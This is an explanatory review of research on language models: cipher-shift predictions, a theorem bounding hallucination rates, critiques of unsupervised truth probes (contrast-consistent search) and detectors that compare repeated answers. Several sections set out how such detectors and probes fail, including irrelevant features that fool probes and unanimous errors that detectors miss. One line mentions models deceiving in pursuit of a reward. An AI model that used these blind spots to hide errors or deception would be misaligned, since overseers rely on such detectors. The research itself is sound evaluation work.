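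One result didn't fit the prediction: GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may differ from C4. This explanation is post hoc, and outsiders can't check it because OpenAI has not released the training data.

The design also leaves open whether next-word prediction in particular is responsible. People reading smudged handwriting also guess the likelier word, and almost any learner does better at what it has practiced more. The results support the claim that models rely on the statistics of ordinary text, but to trace this to the training task, researchers would have to compare models trained on the same text with different tasks.

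McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions from how language models are trained, but they mention no preregistration where they set out their hypotheses and experiments, so a reader can't tell whether early trials shaped the predictions. They chose tasks on which they expected models to make mistakes, since a model that gets everything right can't do worse on rare cases. They posted the code, test sentences and model responses online, so anyone can check the scoring.

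The 2023 preprint put the predictions on public record before Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 were released. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added tests of these models and again found the predicted effects. The preprint did not specify how small a difference would count as a failure, so it falls short of a registered prediction, but nobody could have fitted its predictions to these models' results.

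### Reasoning models and ceiling effects

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1 and found that the probability of the answer still affected its accuracy. On the cipher, accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable.

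On five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 scored about the same on both members of each pair. But it got nearly everything right on some of them, which left little room for an effect of task frequency to show. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. They had o1 sort words that all began with the letter *i*, and they compared shifts of 12 and 13 on messages with less probable wording. In both cases, o1 did better on the common version.

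This was a fair second test, because the 2023 preprint had limited its claims to tasks on which models make errors. However, the researchers designed this test after seeing no effect on the first. If researchers can always make a task harder until a gap appears, the prediction becomes difficult to refute. It would fail more clearly if they fixed the harder versions in advance, confirmed that the model made many errors on them, and still found no gap.

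The length of o1's reasoning is another measure, and it can show differences even when accuracy is near 100 percent. On acronyms, o1 scored 100 percent with first letters and 99.9 percent with second letters, but used far more tokens for the second letters. It also used far more for the rare cipher. On the other three pairs, it used about the same number for both versions, so token counts only partly supported the prediction.

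Tests from 2025 and 2026 add limited evidence about the prediction. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o scored between 0 and 36 percent on ordinary text with the rare shift of 12, depending on the condition. The prediction concerns the gap between this score and GPT-4o's score on a common shift, so this score alone does not test it. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that every model it tested made many errors on names in two of its ciphers. This fits the prediction, because names are hard to guess from the rest of a sentence, but the long chains of steps in those ciphers could also cause errors.

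In April 2026 the programmer Al Sweigart gave several current models a short message in Caesar cipher, and even those that answer without lengthy reasoning could read it (Sweigart 2026, *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*). The safety filters of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, blocked the conversation. The message was ordinary English with a shift of 13, so the theory also predicts success here. A proper test on a 2026 model would compare shifts of 12 and 13 on both likely and unlikely sentences, and count tokens as well as errors.

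### Calibration and the facts a model has not seen

Kalai and Vempala asked how often a language model must hallucinate, that is, state something plausible but false. Their answer depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she gives a 30 percent chance of rain. To define calibration for a language model, they group the statements that the model generates with the same probability. The model is calibrated if the statements in each group have, on average, that probability of occurring in real text. Different wordings of a fact count as one statement.

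A calibrated model can still be wrong often. Suppose a model generates each of ten statements about people's birthdays 1 percent of the time. Two of them are true, and each makes up 5 percent of real text. The other eight are false and never occur there. The ten statements average 1 percent of real text each, which matches the model's rate, so the model is calibrated on this group, but the false ones make up 8 percent of everything it generates. It could avoid these errors by never generating any of the ten, but they make up 10 percent of real text, so it would no longer be calibrated.

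The next step is to estimate what share of new documents will state facts that are missing from the training text. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose a model's training text has a million documents, each stating one fact, and 200,000 of the facts appear only once. If someone removes a document at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the remaining documents don't contain its fact. A new document should be much like the removed one, so about 20 percent of new documents will state a fact that is missing from the training text.

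A calibrated model must therefore give about 20 percent of its probability to statements it has not seen. If nothing in the training text helps separate the true ones from the false ones, and far more are false, almost all of this 20 percent will go to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about what a named person ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where. A model can learn what such sentences look like, but it can't work out which of the unseen ones are true.

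### The bound, with numbers

In its simplest form, the theorem states that with at least 99 percent probability,

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of a calibrated model.

In the example above, suppose that miscalibration is 0.03 and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact. The bound is then 0.20 − 0.03 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 0.16, so at least 16 percent of the model's statements must be false. If miscalibration were 0.15, the bound would fall to about 4 percent. With a thousand documents, the last term would be 0.22 and the bound would fall below zero, so the theorem would not guarantee any false statements.

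The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the training text contains no falsehoods, and that its documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change. Kalai and Vempala made these assumptions to give the model ideal conditions, and they expect real training text, with its mistakes, to lead to more errors. The proof also assumes that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts.

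The theorem's most important assumption, called regularity, is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Weaker versions of the theorem allow some variation. Arithmetic completely violates regularity, because a model that has learned the rules can tell which unseen sums are correct. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect false sums. It also gives little reason to expect invented references to books and articles, because real references usually appear in many places. Those errors need another explanation, such as the model being too small to store every title.

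### Prompts and the option of not answering

The 2023 theorem describes a model that generates statements without a question and has no way to decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) removed both limits. They first considered the easier problem of judging whether a statement is valid, using an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. A language model can be used as a judge by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. Apart from small correction terms, the model's error rate when generating text is at least twice its error rate as a judge.

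This result also covers other causes of error, such as the limits of a model's design. A trigram model, an older kind that predicts each word from only the previous two, can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of", because the pronoun that determines the answer is more than two words back. It must get at least half of such cases wrong, however much text it is trained on.

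For facts with no pattern, Kalai and colleagues recover the earlier result. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday questions. The full theorem guarantees less, because it subtracts 2/364 (there are 364 wrong dates for each person), (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, and the model's miscalibration from that 20 percent. Even with no miscalibration, it would guarantee an error rate of at least about 8 percent for a million examples and 19 percent for a billion.

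They also explain why it is reasonable to assume that a base model, which has only been through the first stage of training, is calibrated. If the statements the model gives high probability made up a larger share of its output than of real text, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training should remove the mismatch.

Developers then train the model further to make it more useful, which can undo this calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before that second stage and much less so afterwards. Hallucinations may persist for a different reason, because guessing can earn a higher score than admitting uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know".

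### What a failed test would count against

Vempala describes the 2025 work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. No experiment can refute a correct proof. If a model hallucinated less than the bound allows, either one of the assumptions was false for that model, someone measured a term wrongly, or the one-in-a-hundred exception occurred. Such a result would count against the theorem's fit to real models, and the researchers would have to find out which assumption had failed.

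Some apparent counterexamples are consistent with the theorem, which applies only to calibrated models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models. But GPT-5 has been through the second stage of training, so there is no reason to assume that it is calibrated. Similarly, a model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it wouldn't contradict the theorem because it would be badly miscalibrated.

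The informal predictions of McCoy and colleagues are easier to refute. They come without stated conditions under which the conclusion must follow, so if a model made many errors on ciphers but was equally accurate on common and rare ones, the result would count against the reasoning itself.

### Experiments that vary the share of once-seen facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained simple models on facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They controlled how often each fact was repeated. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The final rate is well below the once-seen share, but the theorem subtracts miscalibration from that share, and miscalibration also rose.

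Miao and Kearns used the theorem to predict the direction of the effect and did not strictly check the inequality. A flat or falling line would have suggested that the theorem was useless for this in practice. But the rising line is weak evidence for this theory in particular, since anyone who thinks models remember repeated facts better would have predicted it. A more severe test would give a model two kinds of facts with the same once-seen share, some arbitrary and some that follow a rule. If Kalai and Vempala are right, hallucination should track the once-seen share for the arbitrary facts, but not necessarily for the others.

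Miao and Kearns also changed miscalibration while holding the once-seen share fixed. They trained a small T5 model on invented biographies and, late in training, repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose and hallucination fell by roughly 40 percent. In two GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it. The theorem allows a lower hallucination rate when miscalibration is higher but doesn't require one, so the GPT-2 result is consistent with it. The result still counts against treating deliberate miscalibration as a general remedy. After seeing it, Miao and Kearns suggested that the results differed because the two kinds of model process text differently. The journal's reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, who knew the theorem well but also had an interest in it.

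Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, asked whether facts that appear only once in the training text have a benefit. A discovery is a true statement missing from that text, and under the original assumptions a model has almost no chance of producing one. They therefore replaced the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true with the assumption that some lie on a "frontier", where each has a moderate chance of being true. If that chance is one half, a model should produce one hallucination on the frontier for every discovery.

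Researchers trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3, to propose chemical formulas, and varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. They tested the models on materials added to a database after the training data ended. Discoveries rose steadily with the share of examples seen only once, both in this task and in a second one on DNA sequences. When they tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same period as its training data, hallucinations also rose with that share, as the theory predicted.

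Training sets with more once-seen combinations usually also have more variety, which could have explained the result. To check this, Uzunoglu and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 examples that all drew on the same 5,000 combinations, and varied only how many of these appeared once. Discoveries still rose with the number of once-seen combinations. If they had stayed level, variety would have been the better explanation.

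The theorem allows more outcomes than these experiments might suggest. It sets a floor and a ceiling on discoveries, both of which rise with the once-seen share. If the floor is 5 percent of that share and the ceiling is 50 percent, raising the share from 0.2 to 0.8 moves the permitted range from 1–10 percent to 4–40 percent. Discoveries could therefore fall from 9 percent to 5 percent as the share rises and still be within the limits. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that the quantities behind these limits are difficult to estimate, so nobody can yet say what the limits are for a real model.

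The same problem affects their test of calibration. They trained gpt-oss-20b on the same examples three or five times, which made calibration worse where the once-seen share was high, and discoveries stopped rising with that share. They had predicted a weaker relationship because miscalibration reduces the theorem's lower bound. But miscalibration also raises the upper bound, so the theorem would have permitted a steeper rise too. The result supports their informal reading of the theorem, and a steeper rise would have counted against that reading but not against the theorem itself.

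Neither experimental paper mentions a registration in its main text. Kalai and Vempala had published their bound before Miao and Kearns tested it, so the expected direction of that effect was on public record. But the bounds on discovery appeared in the same paper as the experiments that tested them, so a reader can't tell whether the researchers predicted the rise in discoveries before measuring it. The theorems also don't define what counts as one fact. Uzunoglu and colleagues counted combinations of elements in one task and, in the other, DNA sequences that shared at most 150 letters with any other sequence. Both choices are reasonable, but if the experiments had failed, someone could have blamed the counting rule.

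## A proof that a truth detector could find the wrong feature

A model that repeats a popular misconception may still have the correct answer in its activations. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to extract it without an answer key, which would be most useful for questions that people can't answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), depends on an assumption about the logical properties of truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) challenged that assumption with a proof and experiments.

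### How contrast-consistent search works

Burns and colleagues took yes-or-no questions and answered each one both ways. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes the contrast pair "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One statement in each pair is true and the other is false. Burns and colleagues ran both statements through a language model and recorded its activations.

The most obvious difference within a pair is the last word. To remove it, they subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and did the same for the "No" statements. They then trained a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. This number should represent the probability that the statement is true. Call it p⁺ for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ for the "No" statement. Training adjusts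 the weights to minimize the sum of two terms, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so the confidence loss penalizes the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to 0. Both losses are zero only if the probe gives one statement a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0.

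Neither term uses the correct answers. Burns and colleagues expected the probe to find truth anyway, because truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias toward one answer, gave 67.2 percent, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 percent. When the researchers put wrong answers in the prompt to mislead a model called UnifiedQA, the model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS stayed above 82 percent.

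The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used an answer key to choose the end that gave the higher accuracy.

### The proof

In their first theorem, Farquhar and colleagues take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal. They define a probe that gives 1 to the "Yes" statement and 0 to the "No" statement when the question has the property, and does the reverse when it doesn't.

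| Question | Mentions an animal | p⁺ | p⁻ | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Can pigs fly? | Yes | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Is grass green? | No | 0 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Is snow black? | No | 0 | 1 | No | No |

For the first two questions, the consistency loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and the confidence loss is [min(1, 0)]² = 0. For the other two, these losses are [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 and [min(0, 1)]² = 0. The probe has the lowest possible loss but gets half the questions wrong.

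Nothing in this calculation depends on animals. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to answer four questions with yes or no, and all 16 have zero loss, though only one is entirely correct. With the 600 training questions that Burns and colleagues typically used, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ ways. (A real probe can only approach 0 and 1, so its loss approaches zero without reaching it.)

The second theorem covers probes that are less certain. For any probe, one can choose any set of questions and replace each probability p with 1 − p on those questions. If the probe gave a pair 0.9 and 0.2, it now gives 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases. The original confidence loss would change from 0.04 to 0.01, because it checks only for probabilities near 0. Farquhar and colleagues considered this a flaw and corrected it by also checking for probabilities near 1, which makes the confidence loss 0.01 in both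 cases. Flipping the right questions can therefore turn a probe for truth into a probe for any other property without changing the corrected loss.

A low loss therefore can't show that a probe has found truth rather than another property it could represent. Labels don't always solve this problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) makes a similar argument about supervised deception probes trained only on cases where the true answer is also the one the task prescribes.

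### From the proof to a prediction

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems show only that probes for the wrong feature exist. Training may not find these probes, and they may not be linear. A probe that only detected animals, for instance, would violate consistency, because it would give the same score to both statements in a pair that mention the same animal.

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how an irrelevant feature can get around this. Suppose a researcher adds the word "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The added word may slightly change how the model represents the final "Yes" or "No". Along some direction in the activations, "Yes" statements might exceed "No" statements by 3 units in Banana prompts and by 1 unit in Shed prompts. Subtracting the overall averages removes 2 units from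 each difference, leaving +1 for Banana and −1 for Shed. The two statements in each pair now have opposite values, as CCS requires, but the sign depends on the added word, not the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues also hypothesized that unsupervised methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. This could be false even though the theorems are correct. The hypothesis predicts that if researchers add a prominent irrelevant feature, the probe will track that feature and do no better than chance on the original task.

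### Bananas, sheds and Alice

They tested this on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and two versions of a smaller model, T5. They compared CCS with two standard methods that ignore logical consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means sorts the data into clusters. They trained each method 50 times from different random starting points.

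In the first experiment, the researchers took prompts for classifying movie reviews as positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. On Chinchilla, the accuracy of PCA, k-means and CCS on the reviews dropped to 50 percent. PCA and k-means mostly identified the added word instead. The CCS probes split into groups, and a substantial number identified the added word with 100 percent accuracy. PCA and k-means still did well at classifying short texts by topic, where the correct answer was more prominent in the activations than the added word.

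The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, positive or negative. The methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to classify the reviews. A probe trained on the correct answers could still classify the reviews, so the model's activations still contained that information.

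In the third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the question itself, but earlier examples in the prompt showed her answering wrongly whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. PCA and k-means were mostly unaffected.

These results support the hypothesis, but they have some weaknesses. The version of T5 trained to follow instructions was more resistant, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before the probes followed it. Adjusting the prompt in this way makes the prediction harder to refute. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probe in the second experiment may not represent Alice's belief, and could instead be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. Finally, they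 reported every training run, whereas Burns and colleagues ran CCS ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. When half of the runs go wrong, the results don't show whether that procedure would have kept a good run or a bad one.

The paper mentions no registration. In one experiment, the researchers copied an instruction word for word from earlier work to guard against choosing a convenient prompt. The instruction told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. Adding it improved accuracy on Chinchilla, especially for PCA and k-means, though the facts in question were the same.

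### Measuring prominence separately

Testing the hypothesis requires a measure of "most prominent" that doesn't depend on what the probe found. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, measure prominence by how much the activations vary along a direction. They also removed one term of the loss at a time to test which part draws CCS toward high-variance directions. On movie reviews, the full method was 87 percent accurate, compared with 81 percent using only the confidence loss and 60 percent using only the consistency loss. The consistency loss, which expresses the logical idea behind the method, contributed much less than the confidence loss, which favored high-variance directions. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' finding that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would.

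Schouten and Bloem also found a case in which nobody had added a distraction. CCS averaged 59 percent accuracy on COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect, such as whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 a.m. Schouten and Bloem then replaced the usual training with a calculation that ranks directions by how strongly they separate the two statements in each pair. The top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the correct answer 70 percent of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run. They interpreted the top direction after seeing the results, but it is a plausible example of an ordinary feature separating the statements more strongly than truth does.

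### Why the method might work anyway

CCS could still be useful if truth is usually the most prominent difference within a contrast pair. Burns and colleagues report that it often is, and researchers design the pairs with that aim. Schouten and Bloem ran CCS from 30 starting points on each of nine sets of questions. Its accuracy averaged at least 99 percent on simple statements about numbers, translations and the locations of cities. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the most prominent feature could turn out to be knowledge.

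The probe's accuracy on questions with known answers is a good reason to use CCS on similar questions, but relying on it gives up the original argument for the method, which was based on the logical structure of truth. For questions that nobody can answer, we can't check whether another feature has become more prominent.

Burns argued instead that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own. They therefore predicted that later unsupervised methods would have similar problems. They published this prediction in December 2023 but did not specify a result that would count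 against it.

### Removing the distraction

Laurito and colleagues tried to fix CCS by changing how it subtracts averages. They first averaged the activations of the two statements in each pair. One statement is true and the other false, so this should cancel out truth while leaving anything the two share, such as an added word. They then clustered the pairs by these averages and subtracted a separate average within each cluster. In the earlier example, this removes 3 units from the Banana pairs and 1 from the Shed pairs, leaving no difference for the probe to use.

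| Distraction | Method | Accuracy, usual averages | Accuracy, separate averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% |

These results, for movie reviews and the model Mistral-7B, also partially replicate the earlier experiments. Alice's opinion reduced the accuracy of CCS to near chance, but only a few of the probes had learned to predict her opinion. Low accuracy on the original task therefore doesn't show that the probes learned her opinion instead, so a test of the hypothesis also has to measure how well they predict it. On other models, Alice's opinion often did distract the probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had found. Laurito and colleagues could not replicate the experiment about companies on any of three models.

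Separate averages did not make the probes less sensitive to instructions. PCA correctly classified 66 percent of a set of true and false claims with a plain prompt and 79 percent with an instruction to avoid myths, whether or not the researchers used separate averages.

### Tests on newer methods

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, responded to Farquhar and colleagues by adding the requirement that the model find the labels mutually predictable. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of true and false labels that meets this requirement. To score a set of labels, the model assigns a probability to each example's label from all the other labeled examples. The method adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, multiplies the sum by a constant, and subtracts a penalty for each logical contradiction, such as marking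 two different answers to a math problem as true. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

This rules out most of the 2⁶⁰⁰ possibilities, since a model can't predict labels that follow no pattern. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the method reached 90.9 percent, compared with 63.0 percent for CCS and 92.0 percent for training on the correct answers. On grade-school math it reached 77.0 percent, compared with 67.0 for CCS. (CCS trains only a small probe, so better labels may not account for the whole difference.)

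But labels that follow a professor's opinion could also be mutually predictable, so truth isn't the only feature that could meet the new requirement either. Wen and colleagues tested a limit of their method with pairs of poems, where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. As they expected, the method did no better than guessing. Almost any theory would predict this failure, because the model had no information about the preference.

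Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, ran a harder test. They gave models a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem and added that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When one solution instead had extra punctuation, most methods lost less than 5 points, and when it had a different tense, less than 2. Using separate averages for each cluster did not appreciably help when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

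They also used political statements that they could sort either by accuracy or by whether they leaned left or right. When the prompt asked about accuracy, every unsupervised method except combinations of many PCA probes produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The methods that failed included one that is related to Wen and colleagues' method but needs less compute. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had compared such simpler methods with the original in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, and Canavan and colleagues report that this one produced labels about as accurate as the original's.

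These results match what Farquhar and colleagues predicted for later methods. But Canavan and colleagues inferred from the same results that the professor's opinion was more prominent than punctuation or tense. The test would be more severe if each feature's variance were measured before training the probes, as Schouten and Bloem's work would allow.

Canavan and colleagues also trained CCS and PCA on sets in which every solution was wrong, and on sets in which every solution was right. If every solution is wrong, then every statement that calls a solution "True" is false, and every statement that calls one "False" is true. Subtracting the averages for "True" and "False" should then also remove the difference between true and false statements, leaving CCS and PCA with nothing to find. The same should happen if every solution is right. Both methods did get much worse when every solution was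 right, but when every solution was wrong they did as well as with a balanced set, or better. The researchers call this surprising. The argument applies equally to both cases, so it must be missing something about how these probes separate true statements from false ones.

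## Hallucination detectors that compare repeated answers

Many hallucination detectors ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning sign, because if the answers conflict, at least one of them must be wrong. This method needs no answer key and no access to the model's activations. It catches guesses well, but a short derivation shows that it must miss errors the model repeats every time.

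### How semantic entropy works

The best-known detector of this kind comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. (Farquhar also led the critique of CCS.) It first samples ten answers to a question, with enough randomness that they can differ. A second language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital. Finally, the detector computes the entropy of the groups:

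H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_n ln p_n),

where p_k is the share of the answers in group k. A fuller version weights each answer by its probability, but simply counting answers works about as well.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. The correct answer is Canberra.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten different cities | 2.30 |
| Canberra 6, Sydney 3, Melbourne 1 | 0.90 |
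| Canberra 9, Sydney 1 | 0.33 |
| Canberra 10 | 0 |
| Sydney 10 | 0 |

A user who flags every question with an entropy above 0.5 would catch the first two cases. The last row is the problem.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that irrelevant details such as the random seed can change them. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right mutation of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. They say the method does not help when a model has learned a common misconception, deceives in pursuit of a reward, or makes systematic reasoning errors.

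Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on the exact wording and 0.687 for a probe. These figures count all wrong answers, including the kinds the method can't detect. But Farquhar and colleagues withheld the reference passages that came with some questions to induce confabulations, which probably gave them a mix of errors that suited the method.

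An earlier detector checks long answers one sentence at a time. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write a passage about a person, sampled 20 more passages from the same prompt, and measured how well the samples supported each sentence of the original. In the simplest of the five methods they tried, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence, and the score is the share of samples that don't. A sentence supported by 5 of the 20 samples scores 0.75.

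Manakul and colleagues based the method on the idea that a model which has learned a fact will tend to repeat it across samples. Lionel Messi is famous, so a model completing "Lionel Messi is a" will give "footballer" a high probability. For "John Smith is a", it will spread its probability over many professions, and its samples will disagree. This fits Kalai and Vempala's account of facts that appear in a model's training data once or never. But a detector needs the converse, that an answer the model repeats tends to be a fact it has learned. The argument doesn't show this, and popular misconceptions are an obvious exception.

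### Why unanimous errors escape

Semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups. Ten answers of "Sydney" form one group with a share of 1, and so do ten answers of "Canberra". Since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is zero in both cases. Any other score computed only from the group sizes must also be the same for two questions with the same group sizes, even if the model is right about one and wrong about the other.

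AUROC counts a tie as half a correct ordering. Among questions with unanimous answers, every pair of a wrong and a right answer is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Comparing unanimous errors with all correct answers gives an even lower AUROC. If a share u of the correct answers are unanimous, each unanimous error ties with those and scores below the rest, so the AUROC is u/2. If 90 percent of correct answers are unanimous, it is 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

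The argument generalizes to every score computed from the model alone. Suppose a country moves its capital after a model's training ends. The move doesn't change the model's answers, token probabilities or activations, so no score computed from them can show that a previously correct answer is now wrong.

Most errors are not like this. Ten answers with the same meaning can still differ in their token probabilities, and a model may process a misconception differently from a fact. Experiments are needed to determine whether these differences are large enough to be useful, and how often models make unanimous errors. The blind spot would hardly matter if those errors were rare.

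### How common these errors are

*Too Consistent to Detect* studied both questions. The researchers generated one answer from a model with no randomness, then sampled 15 more. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

Which errors meet this definition depends on how random the sampling is. The researchers used a temperature of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 80 percent and another 20 percent. All 15 samples will then match the first answer about 4 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the first answer's probability to 94 percent and the chance of 15 matches to about 40 percent. Many errors that count as self-consistent at 0.5 would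 therefore not count at 1.

The researchers tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so the self-consistent share of all errors rises with size. To illustrate with invented figures, since the paper plots its counts without listing them, if a small model makes 400 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors and a large one makes 100 of each, the share rises from 20 to 50 percent. This shift would lower semantic entropy's overall AUROC on the larger model even if its AUROC on each kind of error stayed the same.

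Other studies give very different rates. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the same answer in all ten samples for about 12 percent of its hallucinations on a set of reading questions. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports that the samples formed a single group for 39 percent of hallucinations on ambiguous trivia questions and 99 percent on summaries of financial texts.

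The 99 percent figure probably overstates how consistent the models were. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped answers whose numbers were similar enough, without checking whether the answers implied each other. Two long summaries that differ in one dollar amount can easily end up in the same group. On GPT-5.4's summaries, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.492, but a related score that used the same similarities without grouping the answers reached 0.750, so the samples must have differed within groups. With GPT-4.1-mini, however, the ungrouped score did no better than guessing.

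### Which detectors miss them

*Too Consistent to Detect* tested four types of detector on both kinds of error. The first three were semantic entropy, the average log probability of the answer's tokens, and P(True), which is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true. The fourth was a probe trained on the model's activations. The researchers tested the probe on the question set it was trained on and on the other set. They used equal numbers of each kind of error so that a probe couldn't do better on one kind just because that kind had more examples. The table averages each detector's AUROC over four models and two question sets.

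| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe, other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The first row mostly follows from the definitions, because the researchers sorted the errors by agreement and then scored them by agreement. Semantic entropy still exceeded 0.5 in two of the eight cases, reaching 0.54 in one. This could not happen with the same samples, grouping and entropy formula as above, so at least one of these must have differed. For example, the detector drew ten samples rather than 15, and a new draw can include an answer that disagrees with the rest.

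The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't compare samples, so they could have done equally well on both kinds of error. All of them did worse on self-consistent errors. The researchers argue that token probabilities might fail because a model should give high probability to an answer it always repeats, and the detectors that use token probabilities did perform close to chance on these errors. But the paper doesn't mention preregistration, so readers can't tell whether this reasoning came before the results.

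The researchers conclude that a model's activations alone may not contain enough information to detect self-consistent errors. But an AUROC of 0.81 is far better than guessing, so the activations do contain some of that information. The lower AUROC on the other question set suggests that part of what a probe learns is specific to one kind of question.

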